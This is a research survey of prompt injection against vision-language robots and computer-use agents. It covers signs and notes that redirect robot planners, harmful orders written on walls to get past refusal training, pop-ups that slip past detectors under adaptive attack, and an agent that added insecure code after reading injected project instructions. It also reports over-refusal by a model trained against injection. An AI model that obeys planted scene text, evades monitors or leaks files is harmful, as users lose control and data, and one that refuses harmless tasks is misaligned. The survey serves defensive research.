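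For most attackers, readable text takes less effort than an optimised patch and needs less knowledge of the target. Liu and Lao reach the same conclusion about their own method. A patch makes more sense when a person will check the image for suspicious wording, or when many users run the same open model, since the attacker can download an exact copy and test the patch in private.

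## Robots that read their surroundings

A robot that runs on a vision-language model can read any writing its camera sees, including a note that a stranger has left on a table. An attacker can therefore use written text on paper instead of an optimised patch. Researchers have tested such attacks on real vehicles, on photographs of a robot arm's workspace and in simulators. These experiments don't show whether anyone has used a sign to attack a robot in ordinary service.

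### From camera frame to motor command

In many experimental robots, the model acts as a planner. It receives a camera frame and the user's command, interprets the scene and writes a short plan. Ordinary software matches each step to an action the robot can perform, such as "grab" or "move forward", and a controller converts that action into motor movements. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write the planning step as

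$$f\big((p_{\text{system}}, I_u),\, v\big) \rightarrow A$$

where $p_{\text{system}}$ is the developer's instructions, $I_u$ the user's command, $v$ the image and $A$ the plan.

Suppose a user tells a sorting robot to put a fruit in the blue basket, but someone has left a note on the table saying that the blue basket is out of use. The note changes only the visual input $v$. The model reads the note, picks the banana and names the red basket as the destination. The software accepts "red basket" as a valid destination, and the arm moves. The attacker has not altered the robot's software, and every part of it has worked as designed.

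Vision-language-action models turn an image and a command directly into movements without writing a plan, so a filter or a person has no intermediate text to check.

### Signs a robot should obey

A robot has to act on some of the writing it sees. It should stop at a "road closed" sign and keep its gripper off a surface marked "wet paint", even if its user has said otherwise. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) considers two simple rules and rejects both for general use. A robot could accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, which might work in a household but not on a public street or in a disaster zone. Or it could ignore all text in the scene, but then it would miss legitimate directions from strangers. The paper points to online videos of self-driving cars struggling with signs held by road workers.

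Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion. A sign telling a car to turn right may lead it around a roadblock, direct drivers to a car park, or send it off a cliff, so they classify signs by the consequences of following them. A sign is helpful if following it keeps the plan within safety rules, and misleading if following it breaks those rules or defeats the user's purpose. The robot can err by ignoring a helpful sign or obeying a misleading one.

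In April 2026, researchers tested seven models on image editing and on planning for a household robot, though no robot carried out the plans. The planning tests used 100 combinations of commands and signs, drawn from 25 indoor scenes, with the text added digitally to each picture. A model counted as following a sign if its plan was closer to the sign's goal than to the user's.

Most models detected over 80% of the signs and copied the words accurately, but were much worse at using the signs. The table shows the share of signs each model followed, with and without the team's defence.

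| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 38.0% |

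GPT-5 followed no misleading signs, but it also ignored more than 96% of the helpful ones. If the test had included only misleading signs, GPT-5 would have tied for safest.

Chang and colleagues don't say which task these figures describe. GPT-4o's score for helpful signs with the defense is the same as in the image-editing results, so the figures probably come from that task, where a helpful sign is a copyright notice or a request not to edit the picture. Chang and colleagues conclude that most models respond more to misleading signs than to helpful ones, especially in the robot tasks, but in this table only Claude does.

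### Separating reading from judgement

The team's defence makes three calls to the same vision-language model:

1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the picture, without deciding whether to act on them.
2. A judge compares the list with the user's command, using examples of the safety rules for that setting, and labels the sign helpful or misleading.
3. A planner acts on the label. If the sign is helpful, the planner sees the sign's instruction and not the user's. If it is misleading, the planner follows the user and disregards the sign.

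Both the observer and the judge are necessary. With only the observer, Gemini followed 36.0% of misleading signs, up from 5.5%, because it now took account of writing it had previously ignored. With only the judge, Gemini's use of helpful signs fell from 45.3% to 0.1%.

Chang and colleagues report that the full defence keeps over 95% of helpful cues and reduces the success of misleading ones to about 3%. Only four of the seven models in the table kept over 95% of helpful cues, and DeepSeek kept just 38%.

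They also say that six existing defences failed because they lost too many helpful signs. That is true of most of them, but having a vision-language model transcribe the signs worked fairly well. In tests on the GPT-4o image editor, transcription cut the success rate of one misleading wording from 28.7% to 6.0% and raised the use of helpful signs from 53.3% to 74.3%. Ordinary text recognition cut misleading success to 2.0%, but it also cut the use of helpful signs to 29.0%. A filter that removed all embedded instructions reduced both to zero. The new defence did better than transcription, at 0.7% and 86.0%.

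The new defence was much weaker against noise optimised by a white-box attacker. These attacks still succeeded 34–56% of the time on a Qwen image editor. JPEG compression limited their success rate to 8% or less, but it also removed nearly all the helpful cues that the researchers had encoded as noise.

Chang and colleagues then tried the defence on a real robot arm, a JetCobot running on GPT-4o. In one case, the user asked the robot to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. The unprotected robot moved the toy anyway, while the protected one raised an alert. In the other, words in a nearby artwork told the viewer to stop and look around. The unprotected robot refused the user's request, and the protected one completed it. These are single demonstrations, which show that both mistakes can happen on a physical robot but not how often.

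The judge also cannot identify who put up a sign. The misleading signs in the main tests called for something unsafe, a new action or a different kind of task. But a forged "road closed" sign would look as helpful as a real one, and the planner would then no longer take the user's command into account.

### Printed signs and moving vehicles

Burbano and colleagues tested whether printed signs could make a small robotic car proceed when the model directing it should have told it to stop for a vehicle parked in front. The attacker could query the model and knew its system prompt, but had no access to its internals. A language model proposed wordings for the signs, and a search program then chose the wording and colours that worked best across many pictures.

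| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The percentages are rates of wrong commands given in response to photographs from the car's camera, not rates of collision. In one example, GPT-4o noted that the car could crash if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The sign gave an instruction, but the model also wrongly treated it as evidence that moving forward was safe.

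Burbano and colleagues also attacked three other systems using simulated scenes and existing street photographs. On pictures that the search had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 71% of the time when picking a rooftop for an emergency drone landing, 82% when driving and 91% when identifying a police car. In a further test, a simulated drone acted on the model's choice. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe. This is better evidence that a bad command leads to a bad movement, though only in simulation.

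The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, attacks with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, while those with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 72.8%.

An attack doesn't require querying the target. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knew only the system's name. Their signs addressed the robot by that name, because four models in a small trial had followed a sign with the right name and ignored one with the wrong name. The researchers chose the wording offline, using a separate open model to check which candidates were easiest to read.

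The tests covered ten models in an indoor and an outdoor simulator, where attacks usually succeeded more than 70% of the time, and six on a real ground vehicle, where the success rate ranged from 80% to 98%. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's reply, which is weaker evidence than the robot making a wrong turn. The results are given as percentages without the number of runs, so small differences between models mean little.

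Distance, angle and blur had much larger effects on the real vehicle:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| Sign 3 metres away | 82% | 89% | 50% |
| Sign 5 metres away | 36% | 28% | 5% |
| Facing the sign | 93% | 98% | 67% |
| Sign at 45° | 69% | 70% | 53% |
| Sign at 60° | 12% | 31% | 3% |
| Very blurred image | 30% | 39% | 25% |

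The results at 60° don't support Ling and colleagues' claim that the attack is highly robust to viewpoint. Distance offers less protection than the table suggests, because a vehicle heading towards a sign will soon be close enough to read it.

All ten of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The newest models in any of the experiments with signs or notes, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, are from 2025. The training that has since made models more resistant to instructions on screens may also help robots, as long as they still follow helpful signs.

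### Notes in a robot arm's workspace

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested the fruit-sorting task in August 2026. They placed 20 printed notes, one at a time, on a real table beneath an overhead camera, photographed the scene in three layouts, and asked three models to plan the next move, which the arm did not carry out. The 5,670 trials included controls with a harmless greeting, which never caused an error. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

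Each model saw 180 combinations of attack note, layout and command, ten times each. The repeats added little variety to the test, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly the same each time.

The averages also combine very different notes. Ordinary-looking labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself succeeded in 57–80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. An attacker would use one of those, so the averages understate the risk from a well-chosen note.

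GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule in the command. Notes that proposed a different rule never worked under the two simpler commands, but with the full rule they succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

They then split each model's attack success rate into how often its explanation mentioned the note and, when it did, how often the model followed the note.

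| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Attacks succeeded at similar rates on GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the note more often, while GPT-4o was more likely to obey when it mentioned the note. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, which Samarakoon and colleagues take as proof that models don't obey notes unknowingly. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the models had to name the item and basket before explaining their choice. A model may also have read a note and left it out of a brief explanation.

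Three defences worked well on this task. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the model to check its own plan in a separate call cut it to 4.1% and 2.9%. Covering all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. None of the defences harmed the sorting, but sorting fruit doesn't require reading, and a robot that fetches medicines could not work with the labels covered.

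### Several robots sharing one model

When one model plans for a whole team of robots, a note in front of one robot could affect the others. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied this in 252 runs in a simulated kitchen, all with GPT-4o-mini and mostly with five runs per condition. The simulated robots couldn't read, so the researchers added the attacker's words directly to the list of things a robot had observed. They call their success rates an upper bound, because a real text recogniser would make mistakes. The study therefore shows how the planner responds to hostile text it receives, but doesn't measure how often a camera would deliver that text.

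The attacker wanted the robots to break a mug and an egg while they were putting food in the fridge. When the attacker's text appeared only in the observations of the first robot, Alice, the second robot, Bob, took at least one of the actions the attacker wanted in all five runs, and in three of five runs in a later repeat. When the text appeared only in Bob's observations, Alice never took any of those actions. With three robots, text given to the first affected the other two, and text given to the last affected neither of the others.

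A language model reads its whole prompt before it writes anything, and this prompt contains both robots' observations. That conflicts with Nagaraja and colleagues' explanation that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches Bob's observations. The robots' order in the prompt may still influence which one gets the job, but they did not swap the order to test this.

In 13 of the 30 attacks on teams, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the user's task. A supervisor who only checked that the food was in the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. Longer attacks were harder to complete. In single-robot tests with text in the observations, robots completed an average of 63% of the attacker's steps when the goal was to break two objects, but 15% when it was a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave.

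Giving each robot its own model call stopped the text Alice read from affecting Bob in all five runs, although Alice still followed it. However, the robots continued to share a memory, and a revised text's claim that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying reached Bob that way. In one of five runs, Bob finished the assigned task and then broke the egg.

### Harmful orders on a wall

The text in a scene may also be the only instruction a robot has. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested what they call indirect environmental jailbreaks, in which an attacker writes a harmful order on a surface to get past the model's refusal training. They added the text digitally to pictures from a household simulator, and another AI model judged the resulting plans. Across 3,957 harmful instructions, success rates ranged from 21% on Claude 3.5 to 75%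 on Qwen3-VL, with 59% on GPT-4o. The researchers developed the wording with other Qwen models, which may partly explain why the attacks worked best on Qwen3-VL.

In a comparison that appears to use Qwen3-VL, the same harmful orders succeeded 29% of the time when typed as a prompt and 57% when placed in the scene, before any rewording. By contrast, commands hidden in documents usually worked less well as images than as text. But those commands had to compete with the user's question, while this comparison had no user task. The main obstacle here was the model's tendency to refuse harmful orders, which seems to be weaker when the order appears in an image.

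Li and colleagues also used signs to make robots abandon harmless tasks, which cut GPT-4o's success at planning ordinary chores from 53% to 13%. The study reports this as a drop of 56.6%, but its figures give about 75%. Two existing defences reduced the jailbreak success rate only to 52% and 65%. The simulator results show that models will write harmful plans, but not that a physical robot could carry them out.

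### Traps without any writing

An attacker can also cause harm just by moving objects. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) describes scenes in which a normally safe action becomes dangerous. For example, a robot told to clear a desk picks up a box, and a heavy object that someone has balanced on top falls. The robot sees the heavy object but fails to predict what will happen. This differs from prompt injection because the scene contains no planted instruction, and from false evidence because the camera image is accurate.

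The researchers built 143 scene templates, each in three versions: a safe one, one containing the trap, and a control that rearranged the same objects harmlessly, for instance by putting the heavy object beside the box. In simulation, seven robot-control models caused the hazard in 79–93% of trap scenes and 0–1.4% of controls, so the unusual layout alone doesn't explain the failures. People who looked at 30 of the scenes identified the hazards with 95.7% accuracy, averaged over safe and dangerous scenes.

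The high rates partly reflect how the team chose the scenes. It kept a trap only if the robot's usual action set it off, so the results measure how rarely models change their behaviour when they need to, not how often a casual rearrangement would cause an accident. The team also tested two of the models on physical robots, with 60 trials of each version, and found the same pattern.

Their defence is a separate vision-language model, trained on these scenes to predict what each proposed action will do. If it predicts a hazard, it blocks the action and the robot plans again. For $\pi_0$, the most vulnerable model, this cut the hazard rate from 92.9% to 4.3% in simulation, but the success rate in safe scenes fell from 95.7% to 86.4%. On the physical robots, it reduced the hazard rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

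The same check might stop some attacks that use signs, because it examines what an action will do, not why the robot chose it. It could catch a robot that is about to follow a sign into an obstacle. It would probably miss a robot putting a banana in the wrong basket, because that action is physically harmless.

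## Filters, warnings and training against injected content

A developer can try to protect an agent with warnings, filters or extra training, without changing how the agent is built. The agent still takes screenshots, adds them to the model's context and acts on the model's replies. The defenses are meant to stop the model from following instructions injected into the screenshots.

| Defence | Input | Decision | Weakness with images |
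|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | A few sentences from the developer | None of its own, since the model has to apply it | The model still has to work out which words on the screen come from outsiders |
| Delimiters | Markers before and after each tool output | None of their own | They can enclose a whole screenshot, but not one advert inside it |
| Output detector | Each tool output, before the model gets it | Pass or block | Many detectors read only text, and harmless words can lead to a harmful page |
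| Action check | The proposed action, the user's task and usually the screenshot | Allow or block | A screenshot doesn't show where a button leads |
| Training | Examples of attacked inputs with good and bad answers | How much authority the model gives tool output | The examples are mostly text |

### Warnings and delimiters

Warnings are very easy to add, but their effect varies widely between models. *VPI-Bench* tested one in the system prompts of four agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. It reports that the warning lowered attack success on some platforms, raised it on others and had no significant effect overall.

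Warnings worked better in the Repeat-After-Me study, which used newer models. Chen and colleagues tested two warnings and two ways of degrading the image. The table gives attack success rates for tool calls.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
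| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

The warning about tool calls barely affected GPT-5.5, even though it described the kind of phrase the attack used. The results for the other two models probably overstate how well the warning would work in practice, because a real developer wouldn't know the attacker's phrasing in advance. As in the transcript tests, the attacker didn't adapt to the defences. Halving the resolution worked best on GPT-5.5, but it would blur the small print that an agent often needs to read.

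*MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of agents facing forged interface content, found that a safety instruction made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all. The paper recommends adding controls outside the model.

Delimiters have a more basic problem. Programmers borrowed the idea of delimiting text from databases, where a parser follows fixed rules about what a quotation mark encloses. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Render Before Reading* that a language model has no such rules and that an attacker can imitate the markers. The combined text-and-image attack on OpenClaw did this by faking the end of the untrusted section.

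An alternative is to separate trusted from untrusted content by format. The agent's software converts every text result from a tool into an image, while the user's request stays as text. When researchers gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, every model followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. In tests of adaptive attacks on a tool-using agent, the conversion cut the worst-case attack success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 83.3% to 31.0% on GPT-5.4 mini. It also lowered both models' success rates on programming tasks, which require exact copying, by 9–10 percentage points.

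This protects agents that read page text or emails. The team says it doesn't protect against image-based attacks, so it doesn't help agents that work from screenshots, where the attacker's words already arrive as pixels. The advantage may also shrink. It was largely absent before instruction training, and further training on harmless instructions in images weakened it. Developers who teach models to operate screens may be giving them similar training.

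### How SnapGuard checks a screenshot

ScaleGuard checks only for text that appears when software shrinks an image. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) is a more general detector that examines each screenshot before the agent acts. It uses simple image statistics and text recognition instead of a large model.

It begins by measuring how varied the picture is. Du and colleagues expected injected content to make a page unusually smooth, for example by covering a busy layout with a plain box. SnapGuard converts the screenshot to greyscale and calculates $g$, the rate at which brightness changes at each pixel. Its smoothness score is the variance of $g$ across the image:

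$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$$

Suppose $g$ is 100 at half the pixels in an area and 0 at the rest. The average of $g$ is 50 and the average of $g^2$ is 5,000, so $\phi$ is 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500. If a plain pop-up leaves only one pixel in ten at 100, $\phi$ falls to 1,000 − 100 = 900. SnapGuard treats any score below 4,450 as suspicious, a threshold the researchers chose so that it would flag about 5% of benign images. In their examples, two benign images scored about 17,000 and two attacked ones scored 457 and 2,672.

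SnapGuard then looks for faint text. It inverts every pixel brighter than 240, so a background of 250 becomes 5 while letters at 236 stay the same. This turns almost invisible words into pale letters on black. An OCR engine reads both the original and the altered picture, and SnapGuard searches the combined text for prompts to click something, requests for login details, invitations to follow a link, and commands to override earlier instructions.

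On a benchmark with eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and flagged 9% of benign images, averaged across categories. It took 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on text recognition. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. GPT-4o was better at finding pop-ups and readable instructions. SnapGuard's higher average came from attacks that alter an image's pixels, which GPT-4o almost always missed.

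SnapGuard depends on several assumptions that an attacker could break:

- **Attacked pages are smooth.** A pop-up on a busy background may pass, and a small altered photograph hardly changes the score for a whole page. SnapGuard caught only 13% of attacks in which a product image had been altered and the detector saw the full screenshot.
- **Honest images are varied.** A login form or a crop of a mostly white invoice may look suspicious. SnapGuard flagged 14% of benign screenshots, compared with 4% of benign embedded images.
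- **Faint text and its background fall on opposite sides of 240.** Letters at 244 on a background of 250 both flip, which leaves the same difference of 6 between them.
- **Attackers use recognisable phrases.** A request worded like an ordinary site notice may match none of the patterns, or the same patterns as a genuine notice.

### False alarms on ordinary screenshots

About 70% of the images in SnapGuard's test were malicious, while an agent at work meets very few attacks. Suppose that one screenshot in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile screenshots and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million screenshots, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

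$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

If the bookkeeper's agent takes 200 screenshots a day, this detector raises about two false alarms daily, while a hostile screenshot arrives about once every 50 days. By then the bookkeeper has dismissed around 100 warnings and may well dismiss the real one too. With SnapGuard's 66% detection rate and 14% false alarm rate, about one alarm in 2,100 would be genuine.

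Running a second detector on the flagged screenshots could help a lot. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were independent, about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms would remain, so 47% of alarms would be correct. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two detectors that examine the same pixels will often misclassify the same unusual pages.

### Adaptive attacks on protected web agents

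The most direct test of these defences is AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., November 2026). Its pop-ups look like routine notices asking the visitor to pass a security check, sign in, or allow notifications or a browser extension. The harm comes from the button, which downloads a file or opens a sign-in or permission page that belongs to the attacker. The screenshot doesn't show where the button leads.

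The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The computer-use agent saw only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each agent was tested three times on each of 180 attack pages across ten imitation websites. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in form or granted the permission before a defence intervened.

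The defences worked at three levels:

- **Prompt.** Three were warnings from earlier studies. A fourth, In-Context Defense, showed the agent worked examples of spotting something suspicious before acting.
- **Content.** These were SnapGuard, two sizes of a small trained detector called WARD, and three simpler detectors.
- **Action.** DeAction gives a guard model the user's task, the screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action, and asks whether the action serves the task. The click-target check asks a narrower question, whether the button looks like one the agent may press.

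For the adaptive attack, another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B received a description of the defence, but not its code or internals. It had up to ten tries per page to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's background, based on how the defence and the agent responded. It could not change the user's task or the button's destination. The table shows success rates for fixed pages, then for adapted ones.

| Defence | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent |
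|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Three warnings | 89.4–93.7% → 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% → 98.7–99.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
| WARD, two sizes | 87.0–88.7% → 92.0–95.4% | 91.5–92.0% → 96.1–96.3% |
| Simpler detectors | 89.3% → 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% → 95.9–96.9% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |

Adapted attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average for both agents. That average is a poor measure of how much adaptation helped, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Adaptation mattered most against defences that had worked on those pages. SnapGuard's early success came almost entirely from its smoothness check, which the attacker could get past by changing how the page looked.

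Many of the adapted rates are higher than the rates with no defence, so the revisions seem to have made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent as well as harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on an unprotected agent, so the gap between 89.3% and 74.1% may understate how much DeAction blocks.

The same defences did far better against the pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, which openly state the attacker's demand. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut attack success against the browser-use agent to zero. But WARD let through 87% or more of the quieter attacks, a weakness that a developer who tested it only on the *VPI-Bench* pages would have missed.

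An attacker may not need to query the target model. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on Qwen and showed them to two other open models with the same defences. The average success rate was 84–92% on Gemma-4-12B and 84–95% on Muse-Glimmer-30B. They didn't test a large commercial model. The newer large commercial models that Saban tested almost always ignored blunt pop-ups, but how they would respond to a routine-looking sign-in notice is still unknown.

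### The cost to ordinary tasks

Zhang and colleagues also ran each defence on clean pages and on pages with an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs (72%) with the browser-use agent and in 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. A user would soon switch off a guard that interrupts harmless runs as often as it did with the browser-use agent. The researchers had replaced DeAction's original guard model with the small Qwen model, which may have worsened its results.

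None of the detectors raised a false alarm in these runs. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, and the runs covered only 20 different pages. In the base-rate example, even a 1% rate produced far more false alarms than there were real attacks.

The team then retrained the larger WARD detector on the benchmark's attack pages. Attack success on the fixed pages fell to zero for both agents, but the false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. On harmless versions of the *VPI-Bench* pop-ups, the false-alarm rate rose from zero to more than 40%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. When the destination is hidden, a fake sign-in notice and a real one can look exactly alike, so no detector given only the screenshot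 could reliably tell them apart.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Training aims to change the model's own response to injected commands. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a study from October with the same lead author as Repeat-After-Me, give untrusted content its own role label and train the model to take no orders from anything under it. Each training example starts with an ordinary request and some data, such as a document to summarise. The researchers insert an unrelated command into the data. The good answer, $y_w$, is the original model's answer to the clean version, and the bad answer, $y_l$, obeys the inserted command. Training then minimises

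$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{R_0}{R}\right)^{\beta}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}, \qquad R_0 = \frac{p_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{ref}})}{p_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the good answer on the attacked input, $x_{\text{inj}}$, divided by the probability that it gives the bad one. $R_0$ is the same ratio for the original model on a reference input, $x_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as $R$ rises relative to $R_0$.

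An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, set $x_{\text{ref}}$ to the attacked input. Suppose the injected command made the original model 100 times likelier to give the bad answer than the good one. A trained model that rates both answers equally then counts as a large improvement, so training pushes it less to change further. SecPO sets $x_{\text{ref}}$ to the clean input, where the original model might prefer the good answer by a million to one. Equal odds are far worse than that reference, so training keeps pushing the model toward the good answer.

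SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each training example, another model tries up to 240 versions of the injected command against the current version of the model being trained, and the strongest is used in the example. The researchers generated these examples with a small Llama model, then reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B. An adaptive attacker with 800 text attempts per case succeeded in 81.3% of cases on the original Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The model's performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

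### Whether the protection carries over to images

SecPO's training data contained no pictures. The team nevertheless tested the Qwen model with Repeat-After-Me, allowing the attacker 1,600 attempts per image.

| Measure | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, attack success | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tool call, attack success | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| OpenClaw, attack success | 80% | 92% | 0% |
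| Accuracy on harmless document images | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

Protection learned from text can therefore carry over to images, though Meta-SecAlign's barely did. The SecPO result covers only one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and one kind of attack, a readable line of text on a document, so it doesn't show how the model would handle optimised patches or the pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI.

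Work on jailbreaks suggests the opposite. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) found that safety training on images protected models better than training on text, and argues that text training leaves the visual part of the model unchanged. The two findings can both be right because refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviors. *Render Before Reading* argues that both are weaker when text is presented as an image. Weaker refusal makes jailbreaks easier, while weaker instruction-following makes it harder to inject commands.

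*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on this kind of transfer. It adjusts the model's internal activations while the model runs, in a direction that makes it less likely to follow injected instructions without making it less useful. A lightweight detector turns the adjustment on when it flags a possible attack, and a later filter checks whether the adjustment worked. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers using a closed model couldn't add it.

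Models that resist injected instructions can also be too cautious. The SecPO study reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of 60 harmless agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and that needless refusals explained much of the gap. SecPO also trains a model to ignore all instructions in untrusted data, but a computer-use agent needs to follow some of them. The study describes following only those that fit the user's request as an unsolved problem.

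The attacks that still worked on SecPO exploited this gap. In a broader set of 1,838 text-based agent tests, 140 attacks succeeded, often by presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the agent read in a project's instructions that the tests would pass only if it added insecure code. It added the code and also completed the user's task. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 cases. The researchers expect future attackers to leave out the instruction and supply false evidence, such as an invented bug report that makes installing the attacker's software look like the obvious fix.

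## Keeping the planning model away from tool output

The attacks that still beat SecPO worked on a model that both read an outsider's text and chose the next action. A developer can give those two jobs to separate models, so the one choosing actions never sees what the tools return. An injected instruction then reaches only a model that can't take actions. False evidence is harder to stop, because the agent still has to rely on what the reading model reports.

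### Two kinds of sandboxing

"Sandboxing" usually means running a tool's code in a confined environment, such as a container cut off from the rest of the computer, to limit what the code can do. It can also mean confining the tool's output to limit what that output can influence.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent runs Python in a container to enlarge part of an invoice. If a malicious file exploits the image library, the damage stays in the container. But the enlarged picture enters the model's context. If the picture contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the model can make the change through the bookkeeper's logged-in browser, and the container doesn't prevent this. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn't stop data exfiltration* (2026) describes this gap in NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed environment for OpenClaw, where the security firm Lasso found several vulnerabilities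 to prompt injection.

Restricting an agent's network access does not always stop it from leaking data. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could by default send data only to a short list of domains. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list included Anthropic's own developer service. The firm Prompt Armor wrote an injection containing an attacker's account key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. A stricter sandbox would block more, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that anything needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Most computer-use tasks need at least one.

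### Privileged and quarantined models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed confining untrusted content to a quarantined model that can't call tools. A separate, privileged model can call them, and an ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between the two.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2, without having received any of the email's text. Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the choice is on the list.

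In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model followed its plan exactly.

Willison (2025) describes CaMeL, DeepMind's defense against prompt injection, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A policy can then allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

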